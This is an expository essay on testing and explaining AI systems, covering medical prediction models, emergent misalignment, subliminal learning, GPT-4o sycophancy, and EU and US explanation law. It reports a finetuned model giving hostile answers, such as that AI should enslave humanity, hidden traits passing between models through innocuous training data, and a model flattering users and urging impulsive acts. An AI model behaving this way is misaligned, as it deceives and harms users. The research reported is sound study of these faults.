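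But the list of inputs would not have been enough to resolve this. A signal that comes from a clinician's judgement, like the priest's visit in Shah's example, can be acceptable if the prediction still arrives in time to be useful. Somebody had to separate the early scores from the late ones to learn how much the sepsis model depended on such signals.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. It was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The new version combines many decision trees and is harder to interpret than the old one,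 but it predicted sepsis better. More than 100 organizations were still using the old version in August 2025.

Even so, the new version's AUC makes the model look more useful than it is. The AUC treats each hospital visit as one case, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff have to interpret each alert. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold to catch 60% of patients with sepsis. Of the patients who triggered an alert, 13% to 26% had sepsis at some point in the visit. But when they counted each score separately, only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold came within four hours of the onset of sepsis. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another 2026 study, the AUC was 0.86 when calculated by patient but 0.62 when calculated by individual prediction.

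The four-system study also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using such early scores. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of the sepsis cases, depending on the health system, and the AUC does not cover them. A hospital can find both problems by reading how the researchers carried out the test, but an explanation of the model would not reveal either.

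### When a test covers only the trained task

Companies often finetune language models, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The obvious test is to check whether the model has learned the new task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a case where this test would have missed the most important change. They finetuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on computer code with security flaws.

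The finetuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original rarely did. According to Nature Asia, it also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. One answer was that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers call this emergent misalignment and also found it in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

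*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two comparisons from the first report of the effect, also published in 2025. Finetuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did finetuning on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The educational examples contained nearly the same insecure code as the examples that did produce it, so the code's apparent purpose seems to have made the difference. A developer who checked only the code in the training examples could not have predicted the result.

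Later research partly explains this. Language models learn to imitate many kinds of character from their original training text, and finetuning on insecure code seems to strengthen the malicious ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before finetuning the model, the researchers identified a pattern in its activations linked to such characters. Removing this pattern from the activations throughout finetuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding it to the model before any finetuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Removing the pattern from the weight updates instead of the activations had almost no effect.

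Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find similar patterns in experiments on four other open-weight models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). Strengthening single features in normal models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and the researchers could also return misaligned models to nearly their original misalignment rates. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they found many stories about villains and domination.

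The explanation is incomplete. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that finetuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the theory does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character can account for everything the model does.

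A set of ordinary questions was enough to discover emergent misalignment without these explanations. The researchers looked for the internal patterns only after they knew what behaviour to explain. Developers could still monitor these patterns during future finetuning, and might notice a problem before testing begins. Such monitoring would be most useful for faults that resemble those already studied.

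### Good performance at the wrong goal

American health systems use commercial software to choose which patients should get extra help with complex health needs. These tools assess about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. Obermeyer and colleagues' *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examines one such tool, using the records of 49,618 patients at an academic hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

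The tool predicted the cost of a patient's care and used it as a measure of illness. By some measures of accuracy, the tool seemed to work well. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Suppose two patients are equally sick, but one will receive $10,000 of care next year and the other, who has trouble getting appointments, will receive $7,000. A model that predicts both figures to the dollar will rank the second patient as less in need. Making the model more accurate cannot correct this, because the developers chose the wrong quantity for it to predict.

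Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The original finding concerned one algorithm at one medical centre, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

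The researchers found the fault by comparing risk scores with signs of illness in patients' records, separately for each group. This supports Krishnan's view that a regulator can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes, but the method works only if the outcome is suitable. An audit that used cost as its measure of need would have repeated the tool's error.

A feature attribution might even have made the tool look better. It would probably have listed earlier medical bills among the reasons for a high score, and a doctor could easily have accepted those as signs of poor health. The explanation would have been faithful to the model, but the patient would still have been ranked wrongly. People needed to know that the tool predicted cost, and its developers could have told them that without any method for looking inside the model.

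OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, decided over the weekend that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

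OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a new version of the company's model had generally looked good in standard evaluations. OpenAI had also given it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, and those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

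OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk and its published specification for model behaviour discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the company's stated approach. A test for sycophancy would probably have caught the problem, so this is partly a case of inadequate testing.

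But the training goal was also at fault. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding responses that score well on several measures, and the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, so sycophancy could improve both the new reward and the results of the trial with users.

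OpenAI reached this account by looking at what it had changed in training and which behaviour those changes would encourage, without having to interpret the model's weights. It describes the account as an early assessment and says that each change had looked beneficial on its own. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let testers' concerns block a release even when the measurements look good.

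### Faults that opacity helped to hide

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks were detecting. They were suspicious because the images with and without COVID-19 came from different sources. In one typical collection, the 408 images with the disease came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 images without it came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources would therefore separate the two groups perfectly.

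The networks had AUCs of about 0.99 on new images from the same sources as their training data. DeGrave and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.70 to 0.76 on images from other sources, so the networks had lost roughly half their advantage over guessing. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, lost just as much. Testing on outside data was enough to detect a problem, but not to identify it.

The researchers then used saliency maps, which are feature attributions for the pixels of an image. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted left-right markers, arrows or the edges of the image. The researchers also trained another kind of network to make images without COVID-19 resemble those with it, and vice versa. This network changed the lungs, but it also frequently added or removed markers.

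The researchers confirmed the result by editing the X-rays. In one pair of images, they swapped the left-right markers between the X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and that of a patient without it. The network's estimate that the patient without COVID-19 had the disease rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much less effect. This is better evidence than the maps alone because it does not depend on the maps being accurate.

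The explanations also revealed a weakness in the test on outside images. The saliency maps and further edits to the images suggested that the networks were using the position of the patient's shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues found that this position differed between patients with and without COVID-19 in both collections of images, so a network could use it to score well at a new hospital without detecting the disease. A network might also be able to use the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in this way, because networks trained to recognise these could do so at new hospitals. This does not prove that the COVID-19 networks used them. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease.

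This is the clearest case in which researchers used explanations to find something that a good outside test could have missed. Once the maps had suggested a shortcut, however, the researchers could check for it with an ordinary experiment. The maps mainly helped them choose which experiments to run.

The faulty models probably did little direct harm. At least one, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether anyone used it to treat patients. DeGrave told his computer science school, the Allen School (2021), that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually relied on laboratory tests. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models for reading scans, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason.

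Researchers have since developed ways to look for shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic model. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, each "detective" is a network that responds to one kind of irrelevant difference, such as sharpness or contrast. If it can separate the images with COVID-19 from those without, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. This method doesn't require explaining the diagnostic model, but it can find only the shortcuts that somebody has thought to build a detective for.

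Checking the data is much harder with subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They instructed one language model, the teacher, to show some trait, such as an obsession with cats, while continuing sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then finetuned a second model, the student, on the teacher's output. The training data did not mention cats, but the student sometimes acquired the obsession anyway, and could answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

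*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reviews the evidence for subliminal learning and attributes the effect to LoRA, a finetuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, and also found it in the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers reproduced it in Google's Gemma-3-4B. If the LoRA explanation is right, developers may be able to avoid the problem by finetuning differently. The explanation is hard to check for the OpenAI models because OpenAI does not publish the details of its finetuning service.

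The researchers found the inherited trait with a simple question, but they knew what to ask because they had chosen the trait. A developer who finetunes a model on another model's output may not know what traits the teacher had. Neither reading the numbers nor testing whether the student could continue number sequences would reveal them. The developer would have to guess which traits to test for, or find a way to detect an unknown trait inside the student.

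## Deciding who needs an explanation and what it must allow them to do

The people who found faults in medical AI systems asked different questions, and an answer to one would have helped little with the other. Hospitals needed to know whether a sepsis alert came early enough to be useful, while DeGrave and colleagues wanted to know which parts of an X-ray their networks relied on.

It is therefore safer to decide what an explanation is for before choosing how to produce it. *A Systematic Method to Understand Requirements for Explainable AI (XAI) Systems* (2019) proposes five steps in roughly this order, in which developers work out what explanations people require and assess what existing tools can supply. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022), in *Explainable software systems*, call explainability an emerging "non-functional requirement", software engineers' term for qualities such as speed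 and security that a customer can specify in advance.

The requirement can have the same four parts as an interpretability claim: a person, a system, a task and a test. A lender might write, "If our scoring model rejects a customer, she must be able to spot a wrong figure in her data. In a trial, nine out of ten customers must find an error we planted." The lender could meet this requirement with a readable model, an added explanation or a letter from an employee.

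*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) argues that people disagree over the word "interpretable" because they belong to communities with different but compatible concerns. If that is right, people who disagree about whether a system is interpretable may have different users in mind.

### Four people and their tasks

Developers need explanations that help them find and repair faults. They can cope with technical detail and run experiments, but the explanation must be faithful, because a plausible but wrong one would lead them to repair the wrong thing. They also need to know more than which inputs mattered. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, give the example of a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A map of the pixels it relied on would help, but the people in charge would also want to know what in the training data led to the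 mistake, since that may suggest where else the system will go wrong. A good test of an explanation is whether the developer can use it to predict new failures and then produce them, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on X-rays.

The user of a system, such as a doctor or a loan officer, has to decide whether to rely on a particular output. Knowing where the system tends to fail is often more useful for this than knowing how it works. An explanation that makes every output more convincing is harmful because the user will then accept more of the wrong ones. A test of the explanation should therefore include wrong outputs and measure whether the user rejects them while still accepting the right ones.

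Someone affected by a decision may want to contest it or to get a different result next time, and each requires different information. Advice on getting a different result should mention only what the person can change, such as her debts. But if she wants to contest the decision, she also needs to know about factors she cannot change, such as her age or where she was born, because these are most likely to be unlawful to use. A lender that sends only such advice could leave out the fact that would win her appeal.

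An auditor or regulator has to judge how a system treats everyone, and cannot rely on examples the company picked. This requires records of many decisions, a description of what the developers trained the system to do, and ideally the ability to run the system on inputs the auditor chooses. A company might one day also provide evidence about the system's circuits, if that evidence proves stable enough.

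### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. For years it was unclear how much information this meant. The main answer now comes from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

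A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached her score, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her information indicating that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her any more.

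An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so she could check the explanation.

The CJEU, by contrast, held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", however complex the calculation, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

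The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting was short and easy to understand, but it did not explain the refusal. The Court held that the company must explain the difference between the assessment it had described to CK and the one that counted against her. A separate right of access lets CK check her own data, but she cannot run the model to check whether the explanation is true.

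Under the judgment, a company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An official may therefore be able to examine a formula that would be useless to the customer and that the company would rather keep from its competitors. The Court also ruled that an Austrian law conflicted with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever that would reveal a trade secret.

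Companies cannot always avoid the right by having one company produce a score and another act on it. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. The rule may not apply if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence.

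### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring and credit scoring. It places duties on providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers, who use it in their work.

*Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, what might reduce its accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. They must describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable". Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able to notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency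 to rely too much on a machine's output.

Both articles therefore define transparency by what it lets the deployer's staff do. A provider of an opaque model could arguably comply if its instructions and warnings were good enough for the staff to know when to distrust the model.

Regulators get more detail. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the provider's technical documentation must contain, beginning with the system's purpose and version. According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, it must also cover the system's general logic, the reasons for the main design choices, the goal it optimises, and "the relevance of the different parameters". Stating the goal is particularly useful, because it would have revealed that the American health tool predicted costs instead of illness. It is less clear what "parameters" means. If it means a network's weights, no developer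 could describe the relevance of each of several billion.

*Article 86* gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects them and that they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This resembles Robbins's view that people are owed an explanation of the decision, not of the tool. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups that had campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must be good enough for consumers to challenge the decision effectively.

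A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, doubts that Article 86 will make much practical difference, because the GDPR already contains a similar right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. But it does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer considered the score and then decided for herself.

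Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, left the wording of the three articles alone but postponed the chapter that contains Articles 13 and 14 and the documentation rules. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the old and new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
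|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that fall under EU product safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, confirms that credit scoring is in the first group. The amendment also lets small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, submit the Annex IV documentation on a simplified form.

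The date for Article 86 is harder to establish. The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing it, so on its face the article has applied since 2 August 2026, the date that the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave before the amendment. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The amended Act also exempts operators of any system that was on the market or in use before its group's new date, unless someone significantly changes the system's design on or after that date. An applicant whom a lender refuses today probably cannot rely on Article 86 and must use the GDPR instead.

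Under the exemption, a private lender that starts using a model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never have to comply with these articles. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

### What American lenders must tell applicants

American lenders have had to explain why they refuse credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender cannot simply reply that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

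The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered, which is close to the European Court's "actually applied". It also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. A notice can therefore satisfy the American rule without telling applicants how much they would have to change.

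The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars, in 2022 and 2023. In its view, a lender cannot use its model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining a decision, and cannot choose the closest reason on a sample form if the real one is not listed. Such guidance is easier to withdraw than a regulation, and the bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. It is therefore worth checking the circulars' current status before relying on them, but the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the statute and the regulation.

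### Two schemes for specifying explanations

A legal duty seldom specifies what kind of explanation will satisfy it. Sheh and Monteath offer a vocabulary for this. Their paper reappeared online in February 2026 but dates from 2018, so it predates today's large language models. It classifies explanations along three dimensions:

- **Source.** An explanation can come from the process that made the decision, or from a separate method that observes the model from outside.
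- **Depth.** It can cover how the model used its inputs, or also how training made the model work that way. At the shallow end, it may merely list the inputs that mattered without explaining how the model used them.
- **Scope.** It can justify particular decisions, or teach someone how the model behaves more generally.

For accidents and legal compliance, the paper recommends the more demanding options for source and depth, with a scope that depends on the task. (It accidentally swaps the names "depth" and "scope" here.) For a household robot that surprises its owner, it suggests that an explanation the owner will understand and accept may be better than a true one. That may be harmless when the robot took an odd route around the furniture, but the case of Dun & Bradstreet's customer shows why it would be a bad rule for credit.

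The categories only roughly match the four kinds of audience. The question "How far would I need to move this attribute to change your decision?" counts as teaching in this scheme, because it concerns the model's boundaries. But a refused applicant also wants the answer for her own case, and it is close to what the European Court suggested telling her. If a rule required only a "justification", she might not get that answer.

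Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, grade the methods that produce explanations. Their framework, TRUST, has five tiers, each of which calls for stronger evidence:

1. The model predicts well, the explanation is faithful, and it is useful to a named group of people for a named task.
2. Independent experts have reviewed the explanations, preferably without knowing which ones are decoys.
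3. Similar inputs produce similar explanations, and different readers understand them in the same way.
4. The method works on many datasets, ideally dozens, including some where the right answer is known.
5. People have acted on the explanations and obtained the results they expected.

Sanchez and Yu grade four methods as robust, partial or unaddressed on each of the five tiers, and none is robust on all of them. The highest-rated method, iterative random forests, finds combinations of inputs that matter together. It is robust on three tiers and partial on two. In a study of heart disease, it suggested five genes and gene combinations, and laboratory experiments confirmed four of them. This is impressive, but five is a small sample. Yu helped develop all four methods, and the framework grew out of work on iterative random forests, so it would be good to see other researchers apply the framework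 to their own methods.

One of the lower grades shows why an explanation's audience matters. Researchers applied a method called CD-T to a language model that reads pathology reports and grades prostate cancer. The method found a circuit inside the model and highlighted the words to which the circuit attended most. Urologists saw that these words were relevant to the diagnosis. But Sanchez and Yu mark the method down because the circuit describes a flow of computation and not a clinical reason. Its meaning is therefore unclear to people without technical training, though it might satisfy a developer.

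Sheh and Monteath's scheme helps specify what kind of explanation a person needs, while TRUST helps judge whether a method can be trusted to supply it. Neither sets a pass mark for a particular task, so whoever writes the requirement must set one. Some of TRUST's tiers also need adapting. For example, a lender does not need a method that works on dozens of datasets if it works reliably on the lender's own model. The fifth tier applies to lending with little change. If a lender tells an applicant that she would qualify if she paid off a debt, and she pays it off and reapplies with everything else unchanged, she should get the loan.

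### One refused loan, three requirements

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to Ana, who owes €5,000 on her credit cards. With a debt below €3,000, and everything else the same, the model would have approved her. A loan officer can override the model, and a regulator supervises the bank. Their requirements might look like this:

| Person | Must be able to | Receives | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Find errors in her data, contest the reasons, and identify a change that would have led to approval | A short letter with the data used, the main reasons (including any she cannot change) and the size of the change needed | The bank reruns a sample of refusals with the stated change, and the model approves them; most readers find a planted error |
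| Loan officer | Decide whether to follow the model or override it | The inputs and their dates, the model's record on similar applicants, and a warning when the case is unusual | Officers override the model in files with planted errors and leave sound decisions alone |
| Regulator | Find out whether the bank treats groups unfairly and whether its letters are true | The model's objective and documentation, decisions by group, and access to run it on new inputs | An examiner reproduces past decisions and finds a bias planted in a test copy |

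Ana's letter accurately tells her what to do, but sending it to everybody to save effort would not show them whether the model applies the same debt limit in every district. One version of the model could set a limit of €3,000 for everyone, while another could set €3,000 in Ana's district and €4,500 in a richer one. Both versions would refuse Ana now and approve her below €3,000, so a letter about her debt would be accurate in either case.

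The regulator needs to tell these versions apart. Suppose each district has 1,000 applicants who differ only in their debts, with 400 below €3,000, 250 between €3,000 and €4,500, and 350 above that. The first version approves 400 people in each district. The second approves 400 in Ana's district and 650 in the other. An examiner can see the difference in a table of approvals, or by changing Ana's address and running the model again at a debt of €4,000. The refusal letters from Ana's district would not reveal it if they all mentioned only debt.

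The table of approvals is not much use to Ana. It might give her grounds for a complaint, but it does not show that her debt was the obstacle or how much of it she would have to repay.

The loan officer could use part of the letter. If Ana repaid €2,500 last week and the bank's figure is a month old, an officer who sees the date can correct the debt to €2,500 and approve the loan. But suppose Ana is self-employed and the model was trained almost entirely on salaried people. The officer couldn't tell from the letter or the approval table that the model has hardly any record of success with people like Ana, though the letter would still describe the model's decision correctly and the table might look fair.

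A readable model would make the three explanations easier to produce. If the bank used a short points score, anyone with the rule could see that the debt limit depended on the district. But the officer would still need to know how often self-employed borrowers had repaid, and the regulator would still have to compare outcomes, because a rule can disadvantage a group without mentioning it.

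## Choosing a readable model or explaining an opaque one

If a short points score predicts loan repayment as well as an opaque model, a bank has little reason to build the opaque model and then look for ways to explain it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) extends this argument to all decisions with serious consequences, including bail, parole and medical treatment. Rudin argues that explanations added to opaque models are unreliable and that readable models are usually about as accurate.

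### Rudin's case against added explanations

If an added explanation always matched what the model computes, people could make their decisions with the explanation and discard the model. If they still need the model, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten. Because of such errors, Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

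An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still be wrong about the reasons for them. ProPublica built a simple model to imitate COMPAS, a program that advises American courts. This model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on it too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation can use race to reproduce the scores of a model that ignores it. Rudin thinks this may have happened with COMPAS.

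She also objects to saliency maps, because they show which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it. In her example, the map of evidence that a picture shows a husky looks almost the same as the map of evidence that it shows a flute.

The argument is strongest against explanations meant to imitate a whole model. An explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, "The model never uses the applicant's district" describes very little of what a lender's model does, but it could be true of every applicant.

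Rudin's practical objections do not depend on this point. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves, and some may not know they need to. COMPAS also needs more than 130 facts about each person. If staff get each one wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. With five facts, it would be about 5%.

### A points score at work

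One of Rudin's examples of a readable model predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again within three years:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more previous arrests | 1 |
| Five or more previous arrests | 1 |
| A previous arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The total gives the risk: 11.9% for −1, 26.9% for 0, 50.0% for 1, 73.1% for 2, 88.1% for 3 and 95.3% for 4.

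A 22-year-old man with three previous arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, would get one point for his record and one for his age, which puts his risk at 73.1%. If two of those arrests belonged to someone with the same name, he could show that his score should be 1 and his risk 50%. His lawyer could also point out that the score doesn't account for whether he has found a job.

An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the facts and the points in this score, though it looks like something a committee might write. RiskSLIM searches over whole-number points from −10 to 10 for every available input to find the combination that minimizes prediction error plus a fixed penalty for each input used. A higher penalty produces a shorter score. The computation is hard, but RiskSLIM can do it within minutes for a moderate number of inputs. One of Rudin's medical collaborators had spent months trying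 to build such a score by hand.

Rudin also describes a model with three rules, based only on age, sex and previous arrests, that was as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. This result is a good reason not to pay for COMPAS. It is weaker evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

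### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided not to use them on patients, because of something they had noticed in a different model.

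That model consisted of readable rules, one of which linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that asthmatics often seek care sooner. A hospital that used this rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had made them less likely to die. Researchers could not ethically collect data without this problem, since they would have had to withhold care from asthmatics.

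The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered the risk. They knew several ways to correct this, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially intensive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could change the weight for asthma to zero or a positive number.

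They could have tested a network for the asthma pattern by adding asthma to a patient's record and checking whether the predicted risk fell. But such a test can reveal only the patterns somebody thinks to look for, as with the hidden input *v* in Shakhovska and colleagues' theorem.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the data with an additive model. It predicts the log-odds of death as a sum:

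log-odds = *b* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + … + *g*₁(age, cancer) + …

Each *f* is a graph that shows how one input changes the risk, and each *g* is a heatmap for a pair of inputs. The model had 46 single inputs and 10 pairs, so a doctor could look through all 56. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that the rules from the 1990s had not revealed. Caruana believes the old neural network had learned the chest pain pattern too, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

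The additive models were also at least as accurate as the opaque ones on the pneumonia data, and almost as accurate at predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive, single inputs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive, with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
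| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

A doctor can repair the model by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. But the data cannot show how far to raise it, because they contain few asthmatics who went without prompt care. The repaired model may score worse in testing, since the test patients received the same special treatment. Whether the original model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that it is correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under normal care.

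Readability helped here because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous. They were less sure about chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues recommended investigating it before changing the model. Deleting every surprising graph would sometimes remove a real effect that doctors didn't know about.

### Whether readable models cost accuracy

Rudin argues on theoretical grounds that we should expect accurate readable models, because many different models can often fit the same table of data almost equally well. Researchers call this group of models the Rashomon set. The inputs in a table usually overlap. Income, rent and postcode all indicate wealth, for example, so a model can leave one out and rely on the others. The outcome also depends on things that nobody recorded, such as a borrower's future illness, which limits how accurate any model can be.

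Two loan models can be equally accurate and still treat many applicants differently. Suppose each is right for 800 of 1,000 applicants, but they disagree on 120. Exactly one model is right in each disagreement, so each is right for 60 of the 120. If a great many equally accurate models exist, Rudin argues, at least one is probably simple enough to read. This is a good reason to look for a readable model, but it does not guarantee that one exists.

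Rudin's own experience supports the argument. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered an additive model, which was as accurate as the opaque ones and won a prize. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and correcting the data improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

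Recent comparisons are more mixed. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tests six methods on 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine, a newer version of Caruana's additive model, had the highest mean AUC at 0.9188. LightGBM and XGBoost, opaque models that combine many decision trees, had 0.9174 and 0.9168. However, 16 of the datasets were artificial, and the boosting machine did especially well on those. The averages imply that on the 24 real datasets it was just behind LightGBM, with about 0.908 against 0.909. The paper's own two readable models, which are more compact, trailed the leading three by 0.006 to 0.014.

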